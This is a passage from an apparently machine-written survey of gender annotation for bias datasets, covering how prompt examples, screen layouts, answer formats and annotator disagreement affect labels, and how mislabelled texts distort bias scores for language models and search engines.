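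This seems odd at first, because the single example was a neutral passage, about a ten-step Korean skincare routine. My best guess is that it showed the model that a neutral text mentions no man or woman at all. The three-example prompt added the passages about male entrepreneurs and about motherhood, both of which make general claims about a gender. These might lead a model not to label a plain description of one man as "male", though the workers would have done so. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, since the researchers tried only one set of examples.

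Asking GPT-4o to give its reasoning raised its kappa on MSMGenderBias to 0.46, its best result there. With the same kind of prompt, its kappa on Grep-BiasIR was 0.86. The gap is unsurprising because Krieg and colleagues wrote the Grep-BiasIR passages to be male, female or neutral, so the right label is usually clear from the wording. The MSMGenderBias passages are real search results, labelled by workers who often disagreed. A high score on Grep-BiasIR is therefore weak evidence that a model can label ordinary text.

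The accuracy figures understate the gap. Accuracy was 91% on Grep-BiasIR and 80% on MSMGenderBias, but a program that always answered "neutral" would be right 71% of the time on MSMGenderBias and only a third of the time on Grep-BiasIR, which has equal numbers of male, female and neutral passages.

GPT-4o labelled 717 of the 893 passages correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Only 636 passages are neutral, so at least 81 of its correct labels were for gendered passages. Its accuracy and kappa together imply that it answered "neutral" for about 87% of all passages, and so got at most about 100 of the 257 gendered passages right. It therefore called more than half of the gendered passages neutral, which can't be seen from the accuracy alone. This matters if the labels go into a fairness score for search engines, which is what Mousavian and colleagues wanted them for.

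The researchers compared the models with an older method that scores a passage's neutrality by counting gendered words. On MSMGenderBias, its kappa with the human labels was 0.39, higher than GPT-4o's when the prompt had no examples. Only four of the 16 combinations of model and prompt in the kappa results scored higher. The comparison slightly favours the word count, which only had to separate neutral passages from the rest. Counting probably did fairly well on MSMGenderBias because the researchers had told the workers to consider which gender's words were more frequent. On Grep-BiasIR, its kappa was 0.27.

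All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published test of 2026 models on MSMGenderBias. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more reliably, but that wouldn't necessarily raise their agreement with the workers, because the question about bias differs from the one the workers answered.

### Annotators who copy the examples

People also pick up more from examples than researchers intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of language-understanding test items written by crowd workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common phrase or sentence pattern in the examples that workers were given in the instructions. On average, 73% of the examples and about 61% of the workers' own items had this pattern. In Quoref, which tests whether models can work out who or what a phrase refers to, 36% of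 the example questions contained "What is the name" or something close to it, as did nearly 60% of the questions in the finished dataset.

This could happen without any copying if the pattern were the natural way to ask such questions. Parmar and colleagues tested this by having graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. For questions about how long events last, the share containing "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. For the Quoref task, the share containing "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. There were only ten participants, but the differences are large.

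The workers in these studies wrote items rather than labelling them, so the results apply most directly to gender datasets written to order, such as InclusiveGender, one of the two datasets in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*. GPT-4o wrote its sentences from a prompt with six examples, such as "The ad-woman said she reviewed her presentation carefully". In all six, someone says, explains or notes something about what they did or think. If GPT-4o copied that pattern as people do, a large share of the sentences will report what somebody said, and a test that uses them may reveal little about how models handle other kinds of sentences.

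The evidence for labelling is less direct. The results on MSMGenderBias show that examples can change a model's labels a great deal, and it would be surprising if they had no effect on people's. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, for instance by giving each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. Annotators rarely need help with "she", so for gender labels I think it matters more to include borderline cases, such as a surname, a pregnant patient and a list with one woman in it.

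### Revising a definition halfway through

Researchers often discover borderline cases only when annotators disagree. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 3,022 texts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili for detecting online abuse aimed at women and gender minorities. Annotators first decided whether a text was gendered, defined as directed at or about women, girls, or other vulnerable gender or sexual identities. They then labelled the type of harm, if any.

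ALTO defines "gendered" more narrowly than most schemes do. "The senator lost his seat" specifies a gender, but it wouldn't count as gendered in ALTO, because the senator is a man and nothing suggests that he belongs to a vulnerable group.

Under the original definition, posts that insulted men with slurs for women weren't gendered, because they were about men, but their wording plainly depended on gender. The researchers met the annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements, including those over these posts. They agreed to count the posts as gendered but, in most cases, not as gender-based violence, since the target wasn't a woman or a member of a gender minority. They made an exception for slurs so extreme that women reading them would probably be distressed. Annotators then relabelled the earlier texts under the new guidelines.

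Here the prescriptive approach works as Röttger and colleagues recommend, with disagreement leading to a better rule. Relabelling is the important step because without it, two identical posts could have different labels depending on the week they were annotated, and nobody using the dataset could tell.

The question was still hard after the revision. Krippendorff's alpha for "gendered" was 0.66 in French, 0.55 in Swahili and 0.40 in Arabic. The Arabic annotators agreed less about whether a text was gendered than about what kind of harm it contained (0.54 for the broad categories). Zhang and colleagues don't give separate figures for labels made before and after the revision, so we can't tell how much it helped.

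They also tested language models on the texts, with a prompt that defines gendered content differently. The prompt's definition covers any text that describes or refers to people on the basis of gender, or that contains gendered slurs or stereotypes. One worked example in the prompt is a post that gives out the phone number of a male Kenyan member of parliament because of his political views. The post is labelled "gendered", although it doesn't seem to fit either the annotators' definition or the prompt's own. A model that learned from this example might treat any post exposing someone's private details as gendered.

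### Splitting one question into several

Many of these disputes arise because one label has to answer several questions at once. If researchers ask the questions separately, annotators who disagree about the overall label may turn out to agree on most of the answers. Here is how three narrower questions would work for some of the texts discussed above:

| Text | Does the wording specify a gender? | Would most readers infer one? | Does it favour one gender? |
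|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is pregnant. | No | Yes, a woman | No |
| Elon Musk is an entrepreneur. | No | Yes, a man | No |
| Men make great entrepreneurs. | Yes, men | Yes, men | Yes, men |
| The material used in jewellery affects its durability. | No | No | No |

Testers can use the first column to find inputs without explicit gender cues, or the second to find inputs that don't bring a gender to mind, without having to guess what an earlier team meant by "neutral". The first question is prescriptive and the second is descriptive, so a single dataset can include both approaches if it records the answers separately.

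*Neuron-Level Interventions*, from May 2026, gives a real example. To check the sentences in InclusiveGender and GCGender, a second dataset of masculine, feminine and neutral sentences, two graduate students answered three yes-or-no questions about each sentence:

1. Does it match its assigned gender label?
2. Does it contain conflicting markers from more than one gender category?
3. Is it grammatical?

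In "The chairman said they would resign," the gender markers conflict. If there were only one question, an annotator who looks at "chairman" would choose masculine, one who looks at "they" would choose neutral, and the reason for their disagreement would go unrecorded. The second question lets both record the conflict. It also lets annotators report clumsy wording separately, so that they don't reject a correct label because of it.

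The two students gave the same answer at least 96% of the time on every question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had designed the sentences to be clear and so nearly all the answers were the same. On InclusiveGender, one student said all 200 sampled sentences matched their labels and the other said 199 did, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of zero. On GCGender, kappa for the same question works out at about 0.52.

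Results were worse for the question about conflicting markers. In the InclusiveGender sample, one student flagged two sentences and the other flagged four. They disagreed about six sentences, so they flagged none in common. The sample contains too few conflicts to show whether people can identify them reliably.

The first question is also weak because the students saw the assigned label and only had to confirm it, so they may have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. None of the three questions is about stereotypes, so a sentence like "They are nurturing" passes as neutral.

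Another way to narrow a question is to ask about one person only. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) describes a check in which two people identified the main character in each of 160 texts written by eight models and labelled that character male, female, non-binary or unknown. The instructions reserved "unknown" for texts that had no single named protagonist or used only gender-neutral terms. The two people agreed on 83.1% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.73. With GPT-4o-mini as a third annotator, Fleiss's kappa was 0.60. If that figure is close to the average of the three pairs, as it usually is, the model's kappa with the two people averaged about 0.53. A model may therefore answer differently from people even when the question is narrow and "unknown" is defined.

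Every extra question takes time, and tired annotators make mistakes. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used a language model to score pairs of texts on 19 categories of persuasive language. Asking people to do the same for 300 pairs would have meant 5,700 judgements per person, so the study merged the relevant categories into a few simple questions. One asked which message sounded "warmer, more emotional, more caring in tone, or more focused on togetherness". People's answers to the merged questions did show the expected gender differences. But someone who finds one message warmer and the other more focused on togetherness has no good answer, and the researchers can't tell which quality decided the choice. Most gender labels would need only two or three questions to separate explicit wording from inference and from bias.

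## Answer options, screen design and disagreement between annotators

When annotators answer two or three questions about each sentence, design choices that look purely practical can change the labels. These include whether the questions share a screen, what order they come in, and whether "unclear" is an answer option.

### The same tweets on five screens

The best evidence on screen design comes from labels for abusive language. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

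| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Each layout had about 180 annotators, so the gaps of around seven points between the highest and lowest shares are very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-screen layout, which the researchers suspect is the most common in practice, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Others may have thought harder about how the two categories differ because they saw them side by side.

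Tiredness may matter too. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they said yes less often to whichever question came second. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers later wished they had added a version with the buttons in a different order.

Labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels from any two layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These differences can't all be attributed to layout, because each layout also had different annotators. The researchers didn't run any layout twice, so we don't know how closely two groups using the same layout would have agreed.

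Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small, older language model, on each of the five sets of labels and tested the resulting models on tweets labelled in all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. No layout was clearly the best. The models' predictions about offensive language differed more than their accuracy did. Models trained on one-screen labels agreed with the other models at an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed among themselves at 0.86 to 0.90. This is fairly good evidence that the layout itself affected what the models learned, because each model learned from thousands of labels, which should average out most individual quirks.

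An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers (Beck and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of question order. Kern and colleagues report that annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hateful when the question about hate speech came first and 39.3% when it came second. The order made little difference for offensive language, which annotators marked in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

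With both questions on one screen, the shares were 41.3% hateful and 40.0% offensive. The one-screen layout therefore produced the highest share of offensive labels in this experiment but the lowest in the later one. Screen design affected the labels in both experiments, but these results don't help predict the direction of a new design's effect.

### Which effects should carry over to gender labels

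There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people labelled sentences as gendered or neutral. The closest one is in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, where Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small open language models 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios. Half of the scenarios don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right response is that nobody can tell.

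Mistral 7B looked the most biased of the three models when it had to choose from listed answers, but the least biased when it could answer in its own words. All three were more likely to avoid a definite answer in free text. When they instead rated their agreement with a statement, their average bias on the unanswerable questions was close to zero, but only because strong ratings in opposite directions cancelled out. People with no view often choose the middle of a scale. The models did so less often, so these results aren't a direct guide to how human annotators would behave.

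Some of the effects on annotators seen with tweets, including tiredness, should also occur with gender labels, because they don't depend on the topic. Because ticking one box is less work than ticking two, annotators would probably miss one of the genders in "My aunt and uncle run a bakery" more often on a single screen with boxes for "feminine" and "masculine" than with separate questions about women and men.

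The order of questions should matter mainly for borderline sentences. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that question order affects answers to questions of opinion more than answers to questions of fact. Whether a sentence contains "she" is a question of fact, but deciding whether "chauffeur" implies a man is closer to giving an opinion. Someone who has just answered a question about stereotypes may be more likely to say that it does.

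The sentences an annotator has just read could have a similar influence. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed that they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several very subjective texts in a row. Similarly, "The nurse finished the shift" might seem more neutral after ten sentences with "she" than after ten about shops and furniture. Showing each annotator the sentences in a different random order, as the Estonian project did, keeps this effect from pushing everyone's label for the same sentence in the same direction, though it doesn't remove the effect.

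Even a question that isn't about the text can shift the answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people did a rating task with an extra step that drew on their lived experience, and 44 did the same task without it. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. The step raised ratings by 0.28 among people in the study's lived-experience group and by 0.40 among everyone else. Both increases are larger than the difference between the two groups, which was 0.20 without the step and 0.08 with it. Asking annotators their gender first might make them more alert to gender, so a project that wants this information should probably ask at the end, as Kern and colleagues did.

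The screen can also draw annotators' attention to particular words. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked six language models who had won the medals in Olympic events, often without specifying the men's or women's event. Students then marked the medal winners in the answers and recorded which event each result was explicitly about. The screen highlighted "Men" and "Women", which helped because only explicit mentions counted. In a scheme that also counts inferences, highlighting those words could lead annotators to overlook indirect clues to gender, such as a patient's pregnancy.

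A label that is already filled in is an even stronger hint. Kern and colleagues expect more projects to have people check labels assigned by a model, and they warn that the checkers may rely too much on those labels. The same risk arose when students checked the sentences for *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*.

The effects would probably be smaller overall on a typical gender dataset than on the tweets. Kern and colleagues deliberately included many difficult tweets, and earlier annotators had disagreed about 64% of the sample. In a dataset where most sentences contain "he" or "she", a different layout may barely change the totals but still change many of the labels on borderline sentences.

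### Four ways to answer a question about a chauffeur

Suppose ten annotators have to decide whether "The chauffeur waited outside" conveys the chauffeur's gender. Four think it doesn't, three think that "chauffeur" means a man, and three can't decide. The answer format determines how much of this survives:

| Format | What the ten answers might look like | What the format loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between masculine, feminine and neutral | 6 neutral, 4 masculine | The fact that three people couldn't decide |
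| The same choice plus "unclear" | 4 neutral, 3 masculine, 3 unclear | Which way the undecided people leaned |
| Rating from 1 (surely a woman) to 7 (surely a man) | An average of 4.8 | Whether a rating of 4 means "neutral" or "I don't know" |
| Best-worst scaling, which ranks sentences against each other | A place between more and less gendered sentences | The point at which a sentence stops being neutral |

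When annotators must choose a label, the least certain ones can decide the result. For example, four of ten annotators might consider a sentence neutral and three masculine, while three are undecided. The sentence is labelled neutral by six votes to four if two of the undecided annotators choose "neutral", but masculine by six votes to four if all three choose "masculine". The final label alone doesn't show how easily the result could have been different.

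An "unclear" option avoids this but is hard to word for gender labels, because a neutral sentence often leaves a person's gender unclear. One annotator might choose "unclear" because the sentence doesn't say, while another chooses "neutral" for the same reason. Offering "The sentence doesn't say" and "I can't decide" as separate answers would be safer.

People also seem to rarely agree on an option such as "Not Sure", even when the item is contested. To build the GAP dataset, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018, *Mind the GAP*) showed three people Wikipedia passages containing a pronoun and two names, and asked whom the pronoun referred to. "Not Sure" was the majority answer for only 14 passages, while all three people gave different answers for 194 others.

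*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Annotators decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether it was negative, positive or neutral about gender, or whether they were unsure. Only 17 comments had a majority for "unsure", compared with 362 on which no two annotators agreed. Individual annotators may have chosen "unsure" more often than these figures suggest, but researchers can't rely on the option to identify contested items, because two annotators can both be confident and give opposite answers.

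Ratings record how strongly a sentence suggests a gender, which is why Wan and colleagues used them for physical descriptions. But an average rating doesn't show whether annotators agree. The chauffeur sentence's average of 4.8 could come from people who disagree, or from ten people who all think the sentence leans slightly towards a man. People also use scales differently, so one annotator's 6 may mean the same as another's 5.

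Best-worst scaling avoids scales altogether. Annotators see a few sentences at a time, usually four, and pick the most and the least gendered. Suppose the four are:

- She waited outside.
- The patient is pregnant.
- The chauffeur waited outside.
- The shop opens on Saturday.

If an annotator sees four sentences and picks the one with "she" as the most gendered and the one about the shop as the least, those two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons. Only the comparison between the patient sentence and the chauffeur sentence remains, and other sets of four can determine it.

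*Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023) used this method to measure how biased sentences are, rather than whether they convey gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, generated 1,000 statements with varying degrees of bias. Twenty annotators picked the most and least negatively gender-biased statement in each of 2,000 sets of four. Each statement appeared in eight sets, and two or three people usually judged each set.

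A statement's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators picked it as the most biased, minus the share in which they picked it as the least biased. If a statement appears 24 times, and annotators pick it as the most biased 12 times and the least biased 3 times, its score is (12 − 3) / 24 = 0.375. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.375 into about 0.69.

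Kappa doesn't suit such data, because annotators *should* disagree when two sentences are almost equally biased. Hada and colleagues instead split the answers for each set randomly into two halves, calculated all the scores from each half and correlated the results. They did this 100 times, and the average correlation was 0.86. This split-half reliability is high, but the statements ranged from neutral to openly sexist, and very different statements are easier to rank consistently than similar ones. Both halves also came from the same 20 people, all recruited from Microsoft Research India, so the result doesn't show that another group would produce the same ranking.

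The method also doesn't set a score at which statements stop being neutral. Hada and colleagues read through the statements and chose cut-offs of 0.316 and 0.579 to divide them into three groups. The middle group still mixed some neutral statements with others that mentioned gender, so a tester who needs neutral inputs can't rely on the ranking alone.

Annotators can also explain a simple label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies whether one statement follows from another, and asks annotators for a label, a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6. For the chauffeur sentence, the reason would distinguish someone who answers "neutral" because women drive too from someone who merely found no pronoun. Collecting explanations takes much longer, so it probably makes most sense for a sample of difficult sentences.

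### Test questions can remove careful annotators too

Projects that hire crowd workers often screen them with hidden test questions. Mousavian and colleagues put one in each batch of passages. Judging by the published numbers, most annotators seem to have done only one batch, and so had to pass a single question. These numbers are slightly inconsistent, though, because 54 batches with three annotators each need at most 162 people, and the study had 180.

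A single screening question is a crude way to filter annotators. Someone who clicks at random on one of three answers will pass a third of the time, and a careful annotator who reads that one passage differently will have all their work discarded.

Suppose the test question is "The patient is pregnant" and the expected answer is "neutral". This question will exclude two-thirds of the random clickers, but also every careful annotator who labels what a reader would infer. Agreement among the remaining annotators will rise, which will look like better quality even though part of the rise comes from removing one way of reading. Excluding those careful annotators makes sense if the instructions were to ignore inferences, but if the instructions asked for people's own readings, the filter removes data the project meant to collect. This is reasoning about how such filters work, without evidence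 of whom they have removed in practice.

Using only clear cases as test questions, as Mousavian and colleagues tried to do, reduces the risk. An Arabic dataset shows how much people who pass such tests can still disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in it as sexist or not. The researchers hid 450 clear cases among the comments, and all nine annotators labelled at least 95% of them correctly.

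| Dialect | Lowest rate of "sexist" labels | Highest rate of "sexist" labels | Comments on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 36.7% | 49.2% | 62.2% |
| Egyptian | 32.4% | 36.2% | 70.5% |
| Moroccan | 33.2% | 55.3% | 65.2% |

All three annotators for a dialect labelled the same comments, so the gaps come from differences between the annotators. One Moroccan annotator called about 510 more comments sexist than another did. Based on the published vote counts, the third Moroccan annotator's rate was about 51.5%, so most of the spread comes from one person who used the label sparingly.

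Annotators can use a label about equally often but apply it to different comments. The Egyptian annotators' rates were within four percentage points of each other, but they disagreed on almost 30% of the comments.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's choice of annotators probably also narrowed the range of readings. In a first pilot round, some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. These participants included one of another nationality and one national who was born and living abroad. The researchers then required annotators to be nationals of the target country who were born and lived there. This is reasonable for a dataset about how each community judges sexism, but the table shows only the disagreement that remained after this selection.

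### Disagreement as error and as information

One view is that disagreement between annotators is error and should be removed from the dataset. This argument works best when the instructions define a right answer. If each annotator applies the rule correctly to 90% of sentences, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three annotators will be right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Keeping the individual labels would preserve many mistakes, which readers might take for differences of opinion.

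Biester's Olympic annotations fit this view. Many of the disagreements came from mistakes, such as marking the colour of a medal instead of the country that won it, rather than from differences of opinion.

The other view is that disagreement is information about how people read a text, and that a majority vote discards it. The best evidence for this is that annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other. If carelessness caused all the disagreement, the two rates would be about the same. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments in later batches, and annotators gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average. All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of the comments in the dataset, and one of the three possible pairs agreed on each of the rest, so two different annotators gave the same label about 77% of the time (0.659 + 0.341 / 3).

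Most of the disagreement in that dataset seems to come from stable differences between people. The estimate is rough, since 96 comments is a small sample and annotators may have remembered some of their earlier answers. Chen and colleagues' ratings of masculine and feminine style also suggest stable differences, because people matched their own earlier ratings better than they matched other people's.

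The two views differ mostly over why annotators disagree, and the reason can vary between sentences. Disagreement over "She left early" is almost certainly due to a mistake, but disagreement over the chauffeur probably isn't. Kern and colleagues apply the same distinction to screen layouts. If each tweet has one right label, differences between layouts are noise, but if the labels from every layout are equally valid, a researcher who changes the layout changes what the model learns.

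I think the case for publishing individual labels is stronger than the case for any particular way of using them, because readers can calculate a majority label from individual labels but can't recover the individual labels from the majority. Using individual labels to train models has so far brought modest benefits. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on the share of annotators who chose "sexist", and on each annotator's labels separately. With majority labels, the models' predictions of that share were off by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 23 and 22 points with the other two methods. Training on shares brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. None of the methods reliably identified which comments people would disagree about.

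### What four datasets do with split votes

Webster and colleagues removed the difficult cases from GAP, including the 194 passages without a majority, the 14 with a majority for "Not Sure" and the 1,016 in which annotators thought the pronoun referred to both names. Another quarter of the passages had a two-to-one majority. Those that passed the other filters have the same kind of label as the unanimous ones.

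This suits a test of whether a program can find the right name, since such a test needs a right answer. But it leaves few truly ambiguous pronouns in a dataset of "ambiguous pronouns", so the dataset can't show whether a program recognises when the answer is uncertain.

Removing items can also change which people a dataset covers. Many of the GAP passages in which the pronoun referred to both names were about women with a stage name or a married name. Dropping them left too few feminine examples, so the researchers discarded masculine ones to restore the balance.

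Biester had two students label each Olympic text separately, then had each pair meet in person to relabel the texts on which they differed. The pairs also relabelled texts that failed an automatic check, for example if "Women" appeared in the text but neither student had marked any women's medals. This check can catch a mistake that both students made, which comparing their labels would not reveal.

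Discussion is a good way to fix slips, but it is riskier for matters of interpretation because the more confident person may win. Biester separately marked texts that were themselves ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that denied an event had taken place and then listed its medallists. The main findings held when she left those texts out.

Koch and colleagues publish every annotator's labels for the 9,600 GENDIS comments. No two annotators agreed about the attitude to gender in 362 of the comments, 306 of which came from Nigeria. Discarding these 362 would remove 18.9% of the Nigerian comments that refer to gender, but only 3.1% of the Kenyan ones and 1.0% of the Indian ones. The unresolved comments include phrases such as "big boy" and "man must hustle", which some annotators read as plain description and others as praise or a stereotype.

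The Nigerian annotators agreed less than the Indian and Kenyan annotators even on whether a comment referred to gender at all. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.80 in India and 0.79 in Kenya. Each country had only three annotators and its own set of comments, so the difference may reflect the people, the comments or both.

GENDIS also shows that publishing individual labels is not enough. When Koch and colleagues tested models on the comments, they compared the answers with majority labels and left unresolved comments out of the test of attitudes. As they acknowledge, the scores therefore provide little information about how models handle the cases that people found hardest.

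The Italian dataset GSI:Detect includes disagreement between annotators in its scores. Four annotators answered yes or no to whether each of about 1,000 short texts reflects or refers to a gender stereotype. The score is the share of yes answers, so three yeses and one no give 0.75. The data also include all four answers. The dataset belongs to a shared task at EVALITA, a series of evaluations for Italian language technology. Teams in a shared task test their programs on the same data, and in this one the programs have to predict the score.

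The value is the share of annotators who saw a stereotype in the text, although EVALITA describes it as the degree to which the text reflects one. A mild stereotype that every annotator notices therefore gets 1, while an extreme one that half of them miss, perhaps because it depends on a slang term, gets 0.5.

With four annotators, the share is also imprecise. If 70% of all readers would say yes to a text, the share among four randomly chosen readers will be 0.5 or lower about 35% of the time. The share contains more information than a yes-or-no label, but one person's answer can change it from 0.5 to 0.75.

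### Annotators' own gender

Whether women and men label differently seems to depend on the task. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared male and female annotators on four existing datasets, which covered emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, positive and negative sentiment, and whether a writer is committed to a statement being true. They found almost no significant differences, except that men chose intermediate answers such as "somewhat negative" more often when labelling sentiment. Annotators' labels were no closer to those of their own gender than to those of the other gender.

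None of these tasks involved labelling gender, and the researchers point out that earlier work found differences in labels for hate speech. They also compared only three women and three men on the headlines, too few to say much about women and men in general.

*P1SCO* (2026) found modest differences between men and women who labelled the social dimensions they perceived in online texts. Men gave an average of 1.83 labels per text and women 1.70, and they also differed in which labels they preferred. These differences were clearer for Reddit and YouTube than for Instagram. In Chen and colleagues' study, the annotator's gender also had some effect on ratings of writing style, a task closer to gender labelling.

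The evidence on sexism comes from very small groups of annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite an earlier Arabic dataset, ArMIS, in which three annotators' judgements of misogyny differed systematically. But those annotators differed in religious belief as well as gender, and three people are too few to separate the effects of the two or to rule out that one person had an unusual view. Bazaid and Zubiaga made sure that each of their own groups included a woman, but with two men and one woman per dialect, their groups have the same limitation.

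How a project combines labels can matter as much as which annotators it hires. With two men and one woman, a majority vote overrules the woman whenever both men disagree with her. GSI:Detect has three women and one man and averages their answers, so the man's answer always counts for a quarter of the final value.

Almost all of these comparisons are between women and men. Biester and colleagues left out non-binary annotators because the datasets had so few. Non-binary annotators might well read some gender cues differently, such as a "they" that could either leave someone's gender open or be that person's own pronoun.

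## How ambiguous labels change a bias score

A doubtful label can distort a bias score by changing a count if a model wrote the text, or by changing which inputs the score is averaged over if a tester gave the text to the model. The arithmetic below assumes that every text has one right label, which is often debatable for gender.

### Mistakes in counted outputs

Suppose a tester collects texts from a model, labels them, and reports the male share minus the female share. Call the true shares M (male), F (female) and N (neutral). The annotators label a share *a* of the neutral texts male and a share *b* of them female, and get everything else right. Then:

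measured male share = M + aN

measured female share = F + bN

measured gap = (M − F) + (a − b)N

The distortion depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, not on the total number of mistakes. If annotators mislabel 5% of the neutral texts, all as female, the gap changes by 5% of N. It doesn't change if they mislabel 20% but split the mistakes evenly between male and female.

Changing a small share of labels can reverse a bias score. MSMGenderBias, a set of search passages that crowd workers labelled for Mousavian and colleagues, has 636 neutral passages, 113 female ones and 144 male ones, so the gap is 31 passages, or 3.5 percentage points towards men. If the workers had labelled 32 of the neutral passages female, there would be 145 female and 144 male passages, and the dataset would lean very slightly towards women. Those 32 passages are 5% of the neutral ones and 3.6% of the whole dataset.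 This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that 32 of the labels are wrong. But the workers agreed only moderately, so a few dozen debatable labels wouldn't be surprising. To reverse the gap, though, nearly all of them would have to be debatable in the same direction.

Lopsided mistakes have ordinary causes. Annotators who read every generic "he" as male will make *a* larger than *b*, because generic "she" is rarer. A rule that counts "pregnant" as female but doesn't count "prostate surgery" as male will make *b* larger than *a*.

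Annotators can also label gendered texts neutral. If they do this to the same share *c* of male and female texts, the measured gap is (1 − c)(M − F), which is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. GPT-4o labelled more than half of the gendered passages in MSMGenderBias neutral, even with its best prompt. If it missed male and female passages at the same rate, the measured gap would be less than half the true one. Unequal rates can change the sign. If the workers had labelled 32 of the male passages neutral and none of the female ones, the gap would have reversed just as before. Labelling a male passage female moves the gap by two passages, so 16 of those errors would be enough to reverse it.

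Equal mistakes cancel only because this score is a difference. Another common score is the male share of the gendered passages, which is 56% here (144 of 257). If a tester relabelled 64 neutral passages as male and another 64 as female, the gap would still be 31 passages, but the male share would fall to 54%. Missing the same proportion of male and female passages shrinks the gap but doesn't change the male share. Readers can work out both scores if the tester publishes the male, female and neutral counts.

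### Gendered texts among the inputs

Many tests are meant to use only neutral inputs. Let T be a system's average score on inputs that really are neutral. If a share *e* of the supposedly neutral inputs is gendered, and the system's average score on those is G, then:

measured score = (1 − e)T + eG

G can be far from zero even in an unbiased system. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) points out that a search for "pregnancy" or "ovarian cancer" should favour documents about women.

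In an invented example, two search engines are scored for bias, and a positive score means that the results lean male. Of the queries labelled "neutral", 10% are really gendered, most of them about men.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on truly neutral queries (T) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Score on the gendered queries (G) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Measured score | 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.084 | 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.096 |

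Engine B is less biased but gets the worse score. Its G might be higher only because it returns more relevant pages, such as pages about a king when somebody asks about a king. If both engines had the same G, the mislabelled queries would shrink the difference between their scores by a tenth without changing their order.

Mistakenly discarding neutral queries can leave an unrepresentative sample, even though it adds no gender-specific queries to the average. Annotators who reject "nurse salary" because it makes them think of women remove a query for which a biased engine would probably return female-leaning results. T then rises, and the engine's results appear more male-leaning than they are.

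Testers can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing the inputs themselves. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes the 118 queries of Grep-BiasIR as gender-neutral by construction. But these queries reflect what their writers thought of rather than what people search for.

### Search queries picked for their skewed results

Rekabsaz and Schedl used real queries, and their set of 1,765 non-gendered ones is still in use. The way they chose this set affects the score. For each of their seven ranking models, they listed the 500 queries whose results leaned most towards men and the 500 whose results leaned most towards women. Merging the 14 lists gave 3,924 different queries. Three crowd workers labelled each one, and 3,750 got a majority label.

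The bias score is called Rank Bias. It uses a list of 32 words for each gender, such as "he" and "man" or "she" and "woman":

male magnitude of a passage = sum of log(number of occurrences) over the male words in it

Rank Bias of a query = average of (male magnitude − female magnitude) over the top passages

A model's Rank Bias is the average over all queries. The published formula uses the logarithm of each word's count, so a word that appears once adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while "he" appearing three times adds about 1.1. A simpler version gives a passage a male magnitude of 1 if it contains any male word and 0 otherwise. Rank Bias is then the share of passages with a male word minus the share with a female word.

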